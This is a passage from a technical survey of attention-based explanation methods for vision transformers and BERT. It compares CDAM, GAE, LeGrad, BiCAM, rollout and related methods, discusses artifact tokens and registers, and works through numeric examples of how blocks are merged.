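Brocki and colleagues noticed that tokens with zero attention always had a CDAM score of zero. They inferred that the second term disappears, which would leave attention times the value's effect on the class, but said they had no theoretical reason for this. The inference does not follow, because the second term in the formula above also contains $A_j$, so it is zero when attention is zero but can be large otherwise.

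In the earlier example with dog, sofa and cat patches, match scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 produce the attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For the class "dog", gradient-weighted attention gives the patches 1.8, 0.15 and −0.2, while CDAM gives them 3.14, −0.26 and −0.2, so the sofa changes from weak evidence for the class to weak evidence against it. Adding 1 to all three match scores would leave the attention weights and the logit unchanged but raise the dog patch's CDAM score to 3.89. CDAM is therefore closely related to gradient-weighted attention, but its scores have a somewhat different meaning.

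For their main tests, Brocki and colleagues used a small ViT that DINO, a training method without labels, had prepared. They froze it and trained a linear classification head on top, which reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet. The fidelity score in the next table is the area between two curves of the class logit, one for blurring the least important pixels first and one for blurring the most important first. For class discrimination, they chose 1,000 pictures with several objects and subtracted the fidelity of the map for a wrong object from that of the map for the right one. Higher is better in every column:

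| Method | Blocks | Fidelity, several objects | Class discrimination | Fidelity, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | final | 393 | 0 | 771 |
| Partial LRP | final | 348 | 3 | 674 |
| Grad-CAM | final | 643 | 681 | 733 |
| CDAM | final | 632 | 739 | 623 |
| Smooth CDAM | final | 827 | 823 | 890 |
| GAE | all | 643 | 293 | 957 |

On pictures with several objects, CDAM and GAE have nearly the same fidelity but very different class discrimination. In the table, GAE's map for the wrong object still scores 350 on fidelity, more than half the score of its map for the right object. CDAM's map for the wrong object scores −107, which means its ranking is partly reversed. Grad-CAM also discriminates well here, so the final block appears to be a good place to separate classes.

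In the last column, which covers 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, GAE has the highest fidelity and plain CDAM does worse than raw attention. Most of these pictures probably have one main object, so there is less need to tell classes apart. Smooth CDAM adds random noise to the vectors that enter the final block and averages 50 maps, which raises the score from 623 to 890. Noise in a single gradient may therefore explain much of plain CDAM's weakness. Still, the table does not support a general preference for the final block, because the best choice depends on whether the picture contains competing classes.

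CDAM also works without a classification head. In one example, Brocki and colleagues averaged the final [CLS] vectors of 30 pictures of hammers and replaced the class logit with the dot product between that average and a new picture's [CLS] vector. The map then marked the hammer in a picture of several tools, along with the wooden handles of some screwdrivers.

### Artifact tokens in the background

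CDAM benefits from using DINO, because DINO's attention maps are unusually clean. In many other ViTs, the final block gives very high attention to a few isolated patches of plain background, such as sky or wall. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found these artifacts in DINOv2 (DINO's successor), OpenCLIP (trained on captioned images) and DeiT-III (trained on class labels).

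In the largest DINOv2 model, the artifacts are tokens whose vectors have about ten times the usual norm, or length. They make up 2.37% of all tokens and first stand out around block 15 of 40. They occur where a patch closely resembles its neighbours, so the model can discard the patch's own content without losing much information. A linear classifier predicting a token's position from its vector was right for 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of artifact tokens.

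The artifact tokens instead contain information about the whole picture. Darcet and colleagues trained classifiers on one randomly chosen token per picture. For types of aircraft, accuracy was 17.1% with a normal token, 79.1% with an artifact token and 87.3% with [CLS]. The difference on ImageNet was much smaller, with 65.8% for a normal token and 69.0% for an artifact token. They conclude that the model reuses these positions to store and process global information.

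When Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on the same type of model with their own setup, the difference was larger, with 50.0% accuracy for normal tokens and 68.3% for high-norm ones. They also found that high-norm tokens had an advantage of about ten points in two smaller models, DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B. Darcet and colleagues had found artifacts only in the larger DINOv2 models, but size is evidently not the whole explanation. The pattern doesn't hold for every design, since high-norm tokens in one PVT model classified pictures less accurately than normal ones, at 63.5% against 69.3%.

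High attention and high norm do not always occur together. Baxevanakis and colleagues describe a DINOv2-L model whose attention maps have strong artifacts at tokens with ordinary norms. Checking only the norms would miss these artifacts.

### Registers and the clean maps they produce

Darcet and colleagues removed the artifacts by training models with four extra tokens, called registers, that can hold global information in place of the patch tokens. The registers belong to no patch, and the model discards them at the output. A single register was enough to remove the visible artifacts. ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or changed slightly, rising from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2. On one dataset, the score of a method that finds objects from the patch features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1.

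Existing models can get registers without retraining. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the artifacts in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in a feed-forward network in the middle of the model. They added one blank token, copied each neuron's highest activation to it and set the neuron to zero at every other token. The artifacts moved to the blank token, and accuracy stayed the same. When they instead set the neurons to zero at every token, ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%. The model therefore depends on what the tokens with artifacts contribute, even if their positions are misleading.

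Registers make attention maps look cleaner, but in large models they can also hide where the answer comes from. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, measured where [CLS] attends in the final block of DINOv2. In the versions with 21 and 86 million parameters, it attends mainly to patches. In those with 300 million and 1.1 billion, it puts more attention on the registers, and for some images in the largest model it puts almost none on the patches.

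Lappe and Giese then restricted the final block to only patches or only registers. In the two smaller models, the output from patches alone closely matched the normal output across pictures. In the two larger ones it matched poorly, and a classifier trained on normal outputs performed poorly on it. For one picture with a clean attention map, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the block's total attention output, so the two were practically unrelated. In such a case, a map of patch attention explains very little of the block's output.

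Removing the registers does not solve this. In the largest DINOv2 model without registers, the residual connection supplies most of the final [CLS] vector. The vector is already close to its final form one block earlier, so the final attention step makes only small corrections. In the ViT-B/16 that Ghiasi and colleagues studied, by contrast, [CLS] did not need information from the image until the final block. The good results for the final block of ViT-Base may therefore not hold for much larger models.

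### How far gradients filter artifact tokens

Gradient weighting can remove an artifact token only if the token's value has little effect on the class logit. Suppose [CLS] gives 0.5 of its attention to a patch of sky and 0.2 to a patch of dog, and each unit of attention to the dog patch adds 3 to the "dog" logit. Multiplying attention by gradient gives the dog patch a score of 0.6. If a unit of attention to the sky adds only 0.1, the sky patch scores 0.05 and nearly disappears from the map. If the sky token stores information about the dog and a unit of attention to it adds 2, the sky patch scores 1.0 and remains the brightest.

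The classification tests suggest that the second case is common, since artifact tokens often hold a lot of information about the class. In that case, gradient weighting correctly shows that the final block used the token. But it would be a mistake to read the score as evidence in the sky itself, because the information reached the token from other parts of the image in earlier blocks, and a map from the final block alone cannot trace it back to them.

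The evidence on this point is indirect. Darcet and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues show raw attention, while Brocki and colleagues ran their main tests on DINO, which has no artifacts, and used DINOv2 with registers. Brocki and colleagues note that the quality of a CDAM map depends strongly on that of the underlying attention map, which suggests that the gradient does not correct a poor attention map.

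In a model with registers, one can check how much a patch map omits by summing the signed gradient-weighted products for the registers and [CLS]. If these account for most of the total over all tokens, the patch map explains only a small part of the final attention step, even if it looks clean. The residual connection needs a separate check.

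## Combining blocks: products, averages and selected ranges

Earlier blocks move information between patches, so a map from the final block alone cannot show which patches that information came from. Most explanation methods therefore compute gradient-weighted attention in several blocks and merge the results into one relevance map. The merging rule and the choice of blocks can each change which patches score highest, even when each block's map stays the same.

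### The merging rules

Let $E_b$ be the gradient-weighted attention of block *b* for the chosen class, clipped at zero and averaged over heads. GAE, the 2021 method that multiplies attention by its gradient, takes the product of the matrices $I+E_b$, as rollout does with plain attention. Its update rule, $R\leftarrow R+E_bR$ with $R=I$ at the start, gives the same matrix. The other common rules add the maps instead:

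| Rule | Score of patch *j* |
|---|---|
| Product | $\left[(I+E_L)\cdots(I+E_1)\right]_{\mathrm{[CLS]},\,j}$ |
| Mean over blocks | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_{b=1}^{L}(E_b)_{\mathrm{[CLS]},\,j}$ |
| Sum over the last *ℓ* blocks | $\sum_{b=L-\ell+1}^{L}(E_b)_{\mathrm{[CLS]},\,j}$ |

Averaging over a set of blocks ranks the patches in the same order as summing over them. Either method can also add up all the rows of each $E_b$, instead of taking only the [CLS] row, to include the information passed between patches.

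### What a product adds to a sum

With two blocks, the product expands to

$$(I+E_2)(I+E_1)=I+E_1+E_2+E_2E_1$$

In the [CLS] row, the identity matrix affects only the score of [CLS] itself, which the map leaves out. The next two terms together form the plain sum. The last term is the path term, whose entry for patch *j* is $\sum_i (E_2)_{\mathrm{[CLS]},i}\,(E_1)_{i,j}$. It represents information passing from patch *j* to token *i* in the early block, then from token *i* to [CLS] in the final one. With 12 blocks, the product has 4,096 terms: the identity, 12 single-block maps and 4,083 path terms.

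The path terms matter more when the entries are larger. In rollout without halving, every row of an attention map sums to 1, so each block doubles the total and the [CLS] row of *R* adds up to 4,096. The single-block maps contribute only 12 of that. Gradient-weighted entries tend to be much smaller, which is why Chefer and colleagues normalize them in their rules for co-attention. If each row of each $E_b$ added up to 0.01, the [CLS] row of the product, without the identity, would add up to 0.127, and the single-block maps would contribute 0.12 of it, or 95%. With row totals of 0.1, they would contribute 56%.

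When the entries are small, GAE on a ViT is close to a plain sum of [CLS] rows. Multiplying the blocks is meant to track information that one patch passes to another in an early block, but that information enters the [CLS] row only through path terms, so it hardly reaches the map.

The product also depends on the scale of the logit. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the single-block maps 10 times larger and the two-block paths 100 times larger. This can change the ranking of patches, which cannot happen with a sum. Adding the heads instead of averaging them has the same effect, because it multiplies every $E_b$ by the number of heads.

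### The later blocks count twice

The path term has another problem, though this is an inference from the chain rule rather than a published finding. The gradient in an early block already includes everything that later blocks do with the information, so multiplying by a later block's map counts that block's effect again.

A small linear model shows this. It has two blocks with one head each, residual connections and a single number per token. [CLS] starts at 0, the dog patch at 1 and the cat patch at 2. In the early block, the dog position gives 0.4 of its attention to the cat patch and the rest to [CLS], which adds nothing because its value is 0. The dog position therefore becomes 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8. [CLS] attends only to itself and stays at 0. In the final block, [CLS] gives half of its attention to the dog position and half to itself, so the logit is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. The dog patch contributed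 0.5 of this and the cat patch 0.4.

The gradient-weighted entry for the cat patch in the early block is 0.4 × (0.5 × 2) = 0.4. This is already the cat patch's full contribution, including the 0.5 from the final block. The final block's entry for the dog position is 0.9. The merging rules then give these maps:

| | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|
| Actual contribution | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sum of [CLS] rows | 0.9 | 0 |
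| Product | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Sum of all rows | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The product finds the cat patch, which the sum of [CLS] rows misses. But the cat patch's score of 0.36 is 0.9 × 0.4, and both factors contain the final block's attention weight. If that weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25, both patches' actual contributions halve, to 0.25 and 0.2. But the product gives 0.45 and 0.09, so the cat patch's score falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

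None of the rules scores the dog patch correctly, because they all credit its position with everything it held in the final block, including what it had taken from the cat patch. In the product, this happens because the identity matrix passes the full 0.9 back to the dog patch, regardless of how much of that position's content came from elsewhere.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, addressed this fixed residual term. They replaced the update with

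$$R\leftarrow\alpha R+\beta\,\hat E_bR,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

where $\hat E_b$ is $E_b$ with each row scaled to sum to 1. To find *α*, they multiply the tokens' vectors by their gradients, once before attention and once for attention's output, keep the positive values, and compute the first as a share of the two. In the example above, the right *α* for the dog position in the early block would be 0.5/0.9, or 0.56.

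Scaling the rows also removes most of the double counting. All entries in row *i* share the same gradient at token *i*, so dividing by the row's sum cancels the size of that gradient and keeps only its direction. The weakness is that *α* is an average over all tokens and coordinates in the block, so a position that drew heavily on other patches gets the same *α* as one that drew on none. In perturbation tests on models that answer questions about pictures or write captions for them, Huang and colleagues found that the rule improved on the equal weighting.

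### LeGrad: a class score for every block

LeGrad, the method that Bousselham and colleagues presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, avoids the problem in another way. It gives each block a class score of its own, so the gradient in a block does not include later blocks. The score comes from applying the class's weight vector to the average of the block's output tokens $z_i^{(b)}$:

$$s_c^{(b)}=w_c\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^{(b)}$$

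For a model trained on images and captions, $w_c$ is the vector that the model computes for a text such as "a photo of a cat". The map is the mean over blocks of the clipped gradients:

$$r_j=\frac1L\sum_{b=1}^{L}\frac{1}{HN}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial s_c^{(b)}}{\partial A^{(b,h)}_{ij}}\right)^{+}$$

This formula does not include the attention weights. Since the derivative is the dot product of token *j*'s value vector with the gradient at token *i*, LeGrad measures how much the class score would rise if other tokens attended more to token *j*, whether or not they already do. Leaving out the attention weights is a larger departure from GAE than changing from a product to a mean. It is consistent with the earlier result for text, where the clipped gradient alone did almost as well as its product with attention.

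On a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet, Bousselham and colleagues ran the same perturbation tests as Chefer and colleagues. Their scores for the older methods are within about 0.1 of the original ones for rollout and GAE, so the comparison is on firm ground:

| Test | Rollout | GAE | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive AUC, predicted class | 20.06 | 17.30 | 15.20 |
| Positive AUC, correct class | 20.06 | 16.75 | 14.13 |
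| Negative AUC, predicted class | 53.10 | 54.68 | 54.72 |
| Negative AUC, correct class | 53.10 | 55.70 | 56.43 |

LeGrad clearly improves the score on the positive test, where lower is better. The negative test shows no real difference for the predicted class. LeGrad is also faster, processing 96 images per second on a ViT-B/16 against 21 for GAE. Bousselham and colleagues attribute this speed to adding maps instead of multiplying matrices.

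Part of LeGrad's gain comes from using a separate class score for each block. With gradients taken only from the last block's features, its negative AUC for the correct class was 49.32 on the OpenCLIP model ViT-L/14 and 59.55 on the larger ViT-H/14. With a score for every block, it rose to 54.48 and 61.72. GAE scored 50.37 and 56.56, so LeGrad needed the separate scores to beat GAE in this test on ViT-L/14, but not on ViT-H/14.

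Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, though, because the classification head is trained only on the final block's output. An intermediate score comes from applying that head to features it was not trained on, which the model never does when it makes a prediction. A patch could raise the "cat" score at block 5, and block 9 could then reverse the effect. LeGrad's perturbation results suggest that such reversals are not common enough to spoil the ranking, but a high score in a block is weaker evidence about the prediction than a gradient of the real logit would be.

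LeGrad's largest leads come from a localization test on 36,702 photographs with point labels for thousands of classes. On ViT-B/16 it scored 48.4, against 5.9 for GAE and 8.7 for rollout. I would not read this as an eightfold improvement over GAE, because the test rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 and cuts it at 0.5, which leaves almost nothing of a map with a few very bright patches. On ImageNet pictures with object masks, which allow a measure without a threshold, the gap was much smaller, with an mAP of 82.5 for LeGrad and 78.3 for GAE.

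Bousselham and colleagues suggest that gradients also filter out the bright background patches that spoil raw attention maps, because those patches look the same whatever the text prompt. Their results on SigLIP, another image-text model, show a limit to this filtering. SigLIP has no [CLS] token and combines the patches with a final attention layer, so they passed each block's tokens through that layer. Every method they tried, including LeGrad, still highlighted the same background regions for every prompt. To remove these regions, they had to compute a map for the empty prompt "a photo of" and blank out any location that scored above 0.8 in it.

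### How many blocks help, and which are strongest

Bousselham and colleagues also varied the number of blocks they averaged over in three OpenCLIP models. In the negative perturbation test, ViT-B/16 did best with few blocks, whereas ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved as more blocks were included. In the localization test with point labels, all three models improved with additional blocks and then levelled off, and the larger models needed more blocks to level off. The researchers conclude that large models gather information into [CLS] over more blocks.

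The result for ViT-B/16 seems to conflict with the 2021 ablation by Chefer and colleagues, in which combining all blocks worked better than using only the final one on a model of the same size. The two experiments differ in the training data, the signal within each block and the merging rule. Whether or not these differences explain the conflict, the finding that a few blocks are enough for faithfulness applies to one small model at most.

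To see which blocks contribute most, Bousselham and colleagues averaged each block's map over the area of the labelled object in PascalVOC images. They rescaled the values so that the strongest block scored 1 and the weakest 0. They compared three ViT-L/14 models that shared a type of training but differed in data or weights. The last block was strongest in OpenAI's CLIP and in a model trained on Laion400M, while the second-to-last was strongest in MetaCLIP. The middle blocks contributed more in the Laion400M model than in the other two.

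The sensitivity of each block also depends on the class. In every model size and set of weights, the middle blocks were more sensitive for "person" than for other classes. Bousselham and colleagues suspect that the models recognize people early because people appear so often in the training data. They see the variation between classes and models as a reason to average over all blocks, since no single choice would suit every case.

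These profiles probably favour late blocks somewhat. The class vector $w_c$ is matched to the final features, so the gradients of an early block's score may be small inside the object because the vector fits that block's features badly, even if the block is essential. The rescaling also hides how far the strongest block is ahead of the others.

The best block can be quite different for a method built on token features. Bousselham and colleagues got the best results for their Grad-CAM baseline at layer 8 of the 12 in ViT-B/16. Averaging Grad-CAM over all blocks helped very little, raising the localization score from 8.7 to 9.5 and lowering positive AUC from 22.9 to 22.5. They think this is because token vectors have different ranges of values in different blocks, so a few blocks can dominate the average.

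### BiCAM: adding signed maps from late blocks

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, add blocks without clipping. Their method, BiCAM, takes the [CLS] row of each of the last *ℓ* blocks and computes

$$r_j=\sum_{b=L-\ell+1}^{L}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\tilde A^{(b,h)}_{\mathrm{[CLS]},\,j}\left(g^{(b,h)}\cdot v^{(b,h)}_j\right)$$

where *g* is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output at [CLS], and $v_j$ is the value vector of patch *j*. If $\tilde A$ were the model's own attention, this would be exactly the signed gradient-weighted attention of the [CLS] row. Su and Luo soften the attention first, by dividing the match scores by 2 before the softmax. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The scores therefore give more credit to weakly attended patches than the model does, and they no longer add up to the heads' first-order effect.

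Keeping the sign lets a patch count for one class and against another. In one BiCAM example, an elephant counts for "tusker" and a zebra counts against it, and the pattern reverses for "zebra". On PascalVOC, BiCAM's negative area had an IoU of 0.26 with the other labelled objects, while its positive area had an IoU of 0.37 with the target. On COCO, the figures were 0.11 and 0.30. The negative area evidently carries some information, but in crowded photographs much of it falls outside the other labelled objects.

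Su and Luo tested four windows on ViT-B/16 with PascalVOC pictures. Faithfulness here is the area under the curve when they remove the lowest-scoring patches first, minus the area when they remove the highest-scoring ones first. Higher is better in every column:

| Last blocks in the sum | IoU | Recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | .284 | .395 | .475 |
| 8 | .370 | .586 | .463 |
| 4 | .209 | .265 | .457 |
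| 1 | .149 | .182 | .350 |

Localization peaks at eight blocks and faithfulness at twelve. Su and Luo choose eight, explaining that early blocks add noise from low-level features. This fits the IoU results, but the map with all 12 blocks predicts the model's behaviour slightly better, so the early blocks must add more than noise. They may mark things outside the object that the model uses.

Faithfulness is also much less sensitive to the window than IoU is. Four blocks reach 96% of the faithfulness of twelve, and the final block alone reaches 74%. Four blocks have a low IoU because their map covers only a quarter of the object, even though 68% of the pixels it marks belong to the object, compared with 61% for eight blocks. As in LeGrad's test, the maps are rescaled and then thresholded at 0.5, so anything that makes a map more sharply peaked shrinks the marked area.

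The temperature, which divides the match scores, shows the same pattern. At 1, which leaves the model's attention unchanged, IoU fell to .105 while faithfulness was still .447. At 3, IoU was .206 and faithfulness reached .490, the highest in any of these tests. The setting that Su and Luo recommend is thus the best for localization with this threshold, but it is not the best for faithfulness on either of the two choices.

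The choice of window affects Su and Luo's comparison of BiCAM with Attention Guided CAM (AG-CAM), an earlier method that, by their account, brings class gradients into the attention heads and combines all the blocks. On PascalVOC, BiCAM's IoU is .370 and AG-CAM's is .356. BiCAM would have scored below AG-CAM with a window of 12 or 4 blocks, and Su and Luo chose the window on the same dataset. BiCAM's lead in faithfulness, .463 to .427, depends less on the window, since windows of 12, 8 and 4 blocks all beat AG-CAM. On ImageNet the margin shrinks to .382 against .369. Transformer attribution, which also uses every block, scores .340 there, and rollout scores .269.

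BiCAM uses only [CLS] rows, so its window test, like the 2021 ablation, provides little evidence about what patches exchange in the first four blocks. *SkipPLUS* also recommends leaving out the first few layers when explaining ViTs. Three of its four authors later wrote the LibraGrad paper, in which their repaired FullGrad+ did best with equal weight on all layers. Some of the noise in the early blocks may therefore come from faults in the gradient, which passes through more blocks to reach them, rather than from the blocks themselves.

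### Two methods that use every block

*Beyond Intuition* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) also combines all blocks. Su and Luo describe the method as dividing attribution into a perception part and a reasoning part, then merging them across the network with weights. Chen and colleagues tested its faithfulness on BERT, ViT-L, the image-text model CLIP and a ViT that pools its tokens differently, which is a wider range of models than most methods in this area have been tested on. They report clear improvements over earlier methods in all these settings.

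RFEM-Class, from Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, returns to the product but keeps the heads apart. For each head *h*, it multiplies the matrices

$$I+A^{(b,h)}\odot\nabla A^{(b,h)}$$

over all blocks. It then sets every entry to 1 if it exceeds the mean by a chosen number of standard deviations, and to 0 otherwise. The map is a sum over heads, in which each head's weight is its largest value before this step.

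Two features of the product are hard to justify. First, negative entries are not clipped before multiplication, so two of them make a positive path. For example, −0.2 in one block and −0.3 in the next give +0.06, as though evidence against the class were evidence for it, which does not happen with a sum. Second, the product pairs heads that have the same number, but head 3 of one block has no special link to head 3 of the next, because every block mixes its heads before passing anything on. Reordering the heads within a block, along with their matrices, would leave all predictions the same but could change the map.

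RFEM-Class still performed well. On photographs of Mexican buildings in four styles, its deletion AUC, where lower is better, was 0.282, compared with 0.296 for a method that scales attention by its gradient before applying ordinary rollout and 0.345 for rollout without gradients. Its 0.014 advantage over gradient-weighted rollout is small compared with the variation between images, which had standard deviations of about 0.15. RFEM-Class also agreed best with records of where people had looked, with a correlation of 0.489 compared with 0.458 and 0.410. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, AttnLRP came first in a perturbation test, with 8.69 to RFEM-Class's 8.33. Ayyar and colleagues always used all 12 blocks, so the gains come from the filtering and the treatment of heads, and the results don't show whether selecting certain blocks would help.

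### Selected ranges without gradients

Two studies from 2026 vary the blocks used in attention maps without gradient weighting. This separates the effect of the blocks from that of the gradient, but it cannot reveal anything about class-specific evidence.

Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, wanted a small ViT on a weak device to decide which parts of a picture to send to a large ViT on a server. They drew the attention of [CLS] in each of the 12 blocks of DeiT-Tiny. It was noisy in the early blocks, settled on the main object in the middle ones, and drifted towards parts of the background in the last few. Final-block attention has this drift, while full rollout accumulates the early noise. Their solution, layer-selective rollout, multiplies only a chosen range of blocks:

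$$R=(\bar A^{(L_e)}+I)\cdots(\bar A^{(L_s)}+I)$$

To choose the range, they used DeiT-Tiny to select the top 60, 80 or 100 of the 196 patches and measured how often the server's model classified the picture correctly from those patches alone. They varied the starting block but always ended the range at the final block, because it directly shapes the vector passed to the classification head. Blocks 7 to 12 worked best for DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Base, and blocks 5 to 12 for DeiT-Small. In all three models, the selected range beat both the final block alone and full rollout. It also beat gradient-weighted attention over the main range of patch counts on DeiT-Tiny and, although it needs no backward pass, roughly matched it on the two larger models.

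Starting at block 7 treats the vector at each position as if it still represented only its own patch, even though six blocks have already mixed information between patches. The good results suggest that this is a tolerable approximation in these models, which fits Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that patch vectors keep their spatial information until late in the network. But the test measures whether patches chosen by one model are sufficient for another, much stronger one. A perfectly faithful map of DeiT-Tiny would score worse for leaving out a region that DeiT-Tiny ignores but the server model needs. Im and colleagues note that full rollout can outline the object well and still choose worse patches than final-block attention.

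The other study uses pictures of a very different kind. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained a 12-block ViT-Tiny on wafer maps, small grids that show which chips on a silicon wafer failed. The model sorts them into nine patterns, such as a ring at the edge or a scratch. They then fine-tuned a ViT on photographs from MVTec AD, a collection of good and defective industrial products. Deletion AUC, where lower is better, came out as follows:

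| Explanation of the ViT | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout over 12 blocks | .211 | .770 |
| Final-block attention | .367 | .857 |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | .492 | – |
| RISE | .093 | .656 |

Full rollout beats final-block attention on both datasets. On wafer maps, the gap is large compared with the variation between the three models Jia and colleagues trained, where final-block attention scored .340, .359 and .401. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and records the model's confidence, does better than either, so even the best attention map misses a good deal. Jia and colleagues did not try ranges of blocks, so it is unknown whether dropping the early ones would have helped here too.

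They divide rollout's advantage into a part from reading attention directly (.492 to .367) and a part from using all the blocks (.367 to .211). The first part is doubtful. Their Grad-CAM used the last encoder layer and did no better than a random order of pixels, which scored .480, and the example they print is blank. Both results would be expected if the patch tokens at that point have zero gradient. The comparison may therefore reflect a badly placed Grad-CAM more than any general superiority of attention over gradients.

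The absolute scores depend heavily on how the test removes pixels. When removed pixels were set to zero, the ViT with rollout had a better deletion AUC than a Swin and two convolutional networks, each explained with Grad-CAM. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, the score for the ViT with rollout worsened from .221 to .693, and one of the convolutional networks came first with .559. Blurring a small cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it for the model to recognize, which would penalize a map that marks the cluster precisely. The blurring test did not include final-block attention, so the results don't show whether rollout would have kept its lead over that method.

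The ranking of the four pairs also changed on MVTec AD, where the ViT with rollout fell from first to last. Those results come from one trained model per design, and the ViT was the least accurate of the four. Blacking out part of a product may also look like damage, and the model would then keep predicting "defective" however well the map had found the real defect. Even so, rollout had the highest overlap with the true defect masks, with an IoU of .244 compared with .102 to .141 for the other three pairs.

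## Text classifiers: what is known about layers

Nearly all the comparisons of blocks so far come from image models. The formulas for gradient-weighted attention apply to BERT-base without changes, but the comparisons on text are less direct. Without gradients, the final block's attention usually explains BERT better than rollout over all the blocks, which is the opposite of the result on ImageNet.

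### The movie-review test

Chefer and colleagues tested Transformer attribution on film reviews from ERASER, a benchmark in which people marked the passages that justify each label. They fine-tuned BERT-base on 1,600 reviews and explained its decisions on 200 others. Transformer attribution had a higher token-F1 than the baselines at every rationale length from 10 to 80 tokens.

Every method scored higher as the number of selected tokens grew, largely because selecting few tokens limits recall. If annotators marked 120 tokens of a review, selecting 10 of them gives a recall of only 0.08 and an F1 of 0.15, even with no wrong selections, while selecting 80 of them gives an F1 of 0.80. Only the gaps between methods at the same number of tokens are informative.

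The example maps in the paper's appendix help explain those gaps. Rollout put most of its weight on the separator token, [SEP]. Grad-CAM often marked evidence for the wrong class, so its map for "positive" on a negative review could highlight the complaints. This can happen because Grad-CAM multiplies a whole head by one average gradient, even though the head may hold evidence for both classes. Only Transformer attribution found support for each class in the same review. BERT's vocabulary splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and Transformer attribution's maps showed the two pieces supporting opposite classes.

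Partial LRP, which takes relevance from the final block's attention map, gave nearly the same map for both classes. Chefer and colleagues think this helped its score. The annotators marked whole sentences, which often mix praise and criticism, so a map that marks both kinds of word matches their annotations better than a class-specific map does. A method can therefore score higher on this benchmark by failing to distinguish the classes, and Transformer attribution's lead over partial LRP may understate the real difference.

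The test includes no comparison of single blocks, however.

### Why depth can matter differently for words

As in a ViT, a position near the output mixes information from several tokens, but this mixing does more harm in text. Neighbouring image patches usually show parts of the same object, so a heatmap looks much the same if it attributes information from an eye to the ear beside it. In text, a neighbouring word can reverse the meaning. If a heatmap of "never dull" attributes information from "never" to "dull", then "dull" looks like praise.

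Separators are a second difference. Suppose every token gives half of its attention to [SEP] in each of the 12 blocks, and [SEP] attends only to itself. Rollout averages each attention map with the identity matrix, so a quarter of the remaining weight moves to [SEP] in each block and stays there. After 12 blocks, [SEP] has 1 − 0.75¹², or 97%, of the weight, and the ranking of the words depends on the other 3%. Real heads are less uniform, but the example shows how multiplying the maps across blocks can turn a moderate preference for [SEP] into the pattern that Chefer and colleagues observed. A ViT has no separator, which may be one reason why rollout does better on images.

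The length of the value vectors matters too. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026), a study of how information moves within each block of BERT, cites earlier work called norm-based analysis, which multiplies each attention weight by the length (norm) of the vector it applies to. A separator with a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.1 then counts for 0.07, less than a word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2, which counts for 0.2. Gradient weighting already makes this correction and, unlike vector length, also distinguishes between classes.

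### An illustrative sentence

The following example uses invented numbers to show how these effects can make a final-block map differ from an all-block map. A model classifies the sentence "The plot is never dull." It has two blocks with one head each and residual connections, and it represents each token as a single number. The "positive" logit is the final number for [CLS].

"Never" starts at 5, "dull" at −1 and every other token at 0. In the early block, the "dull" position gives 0.6 of its attention to "never" and 0.4 to [SEP], so its number becomes −1 + 0.6 × 5 = 2. All other tokens attend only to [SEP], which adds nothing. In the final block, [CLS] gives 0.4 of its attention to the "dull" position and 0.6 to [SEP]. The logit is therefore 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. "Never" contributes 1.2 to it and "dull" contributes −0.4.

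| | "never" | "dull" | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contribution | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Final block, attention | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Final block, attention × gradient | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both blocks, product | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both blocks, sum of all rows | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Weighting by the gradient removes [SEP] from the final-block map, but only the maps over both blocks highlight "never". No map shows that "dull" counts against the positive class, because the word's score includes the effect of information its position received from "never".

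The final-block map would score poorly on a deletion test here. Setting "dull" to 0 raises the logit to 1.2, while setting "never" to 0 lowers it to −0.4. How often real classifiers behave like this has to be measured.

### Final block against all blocks in BERT

*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest set of numbers, although it was not a study of layer depth. It proposes a way to filter attention heads and compares it with eight other methods on BERT-base. Some of these methods use only the final block and others use all 12.

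Three of their datasets test sentiment (SST-2, IMDB and Yelp). MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates. The scores below are AOPC, here the average fall in the model's confidence when one masks the highest-scoring tokens. Higher is better:

| Map | Blocks | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | final | .374 | .354 | .376 | .135 | .447 |
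| Rollout | all | .337 | .334 | .244 | .137 | .437 |
| Attention × gradient | final | .341 | .236 | .104 | .126 | .449 |
| GAE | all | .423 | .384 | .404 | .144 | .447 |
| Random selection of heads | all | .432 | .387 | .426 | .142 | .448 |
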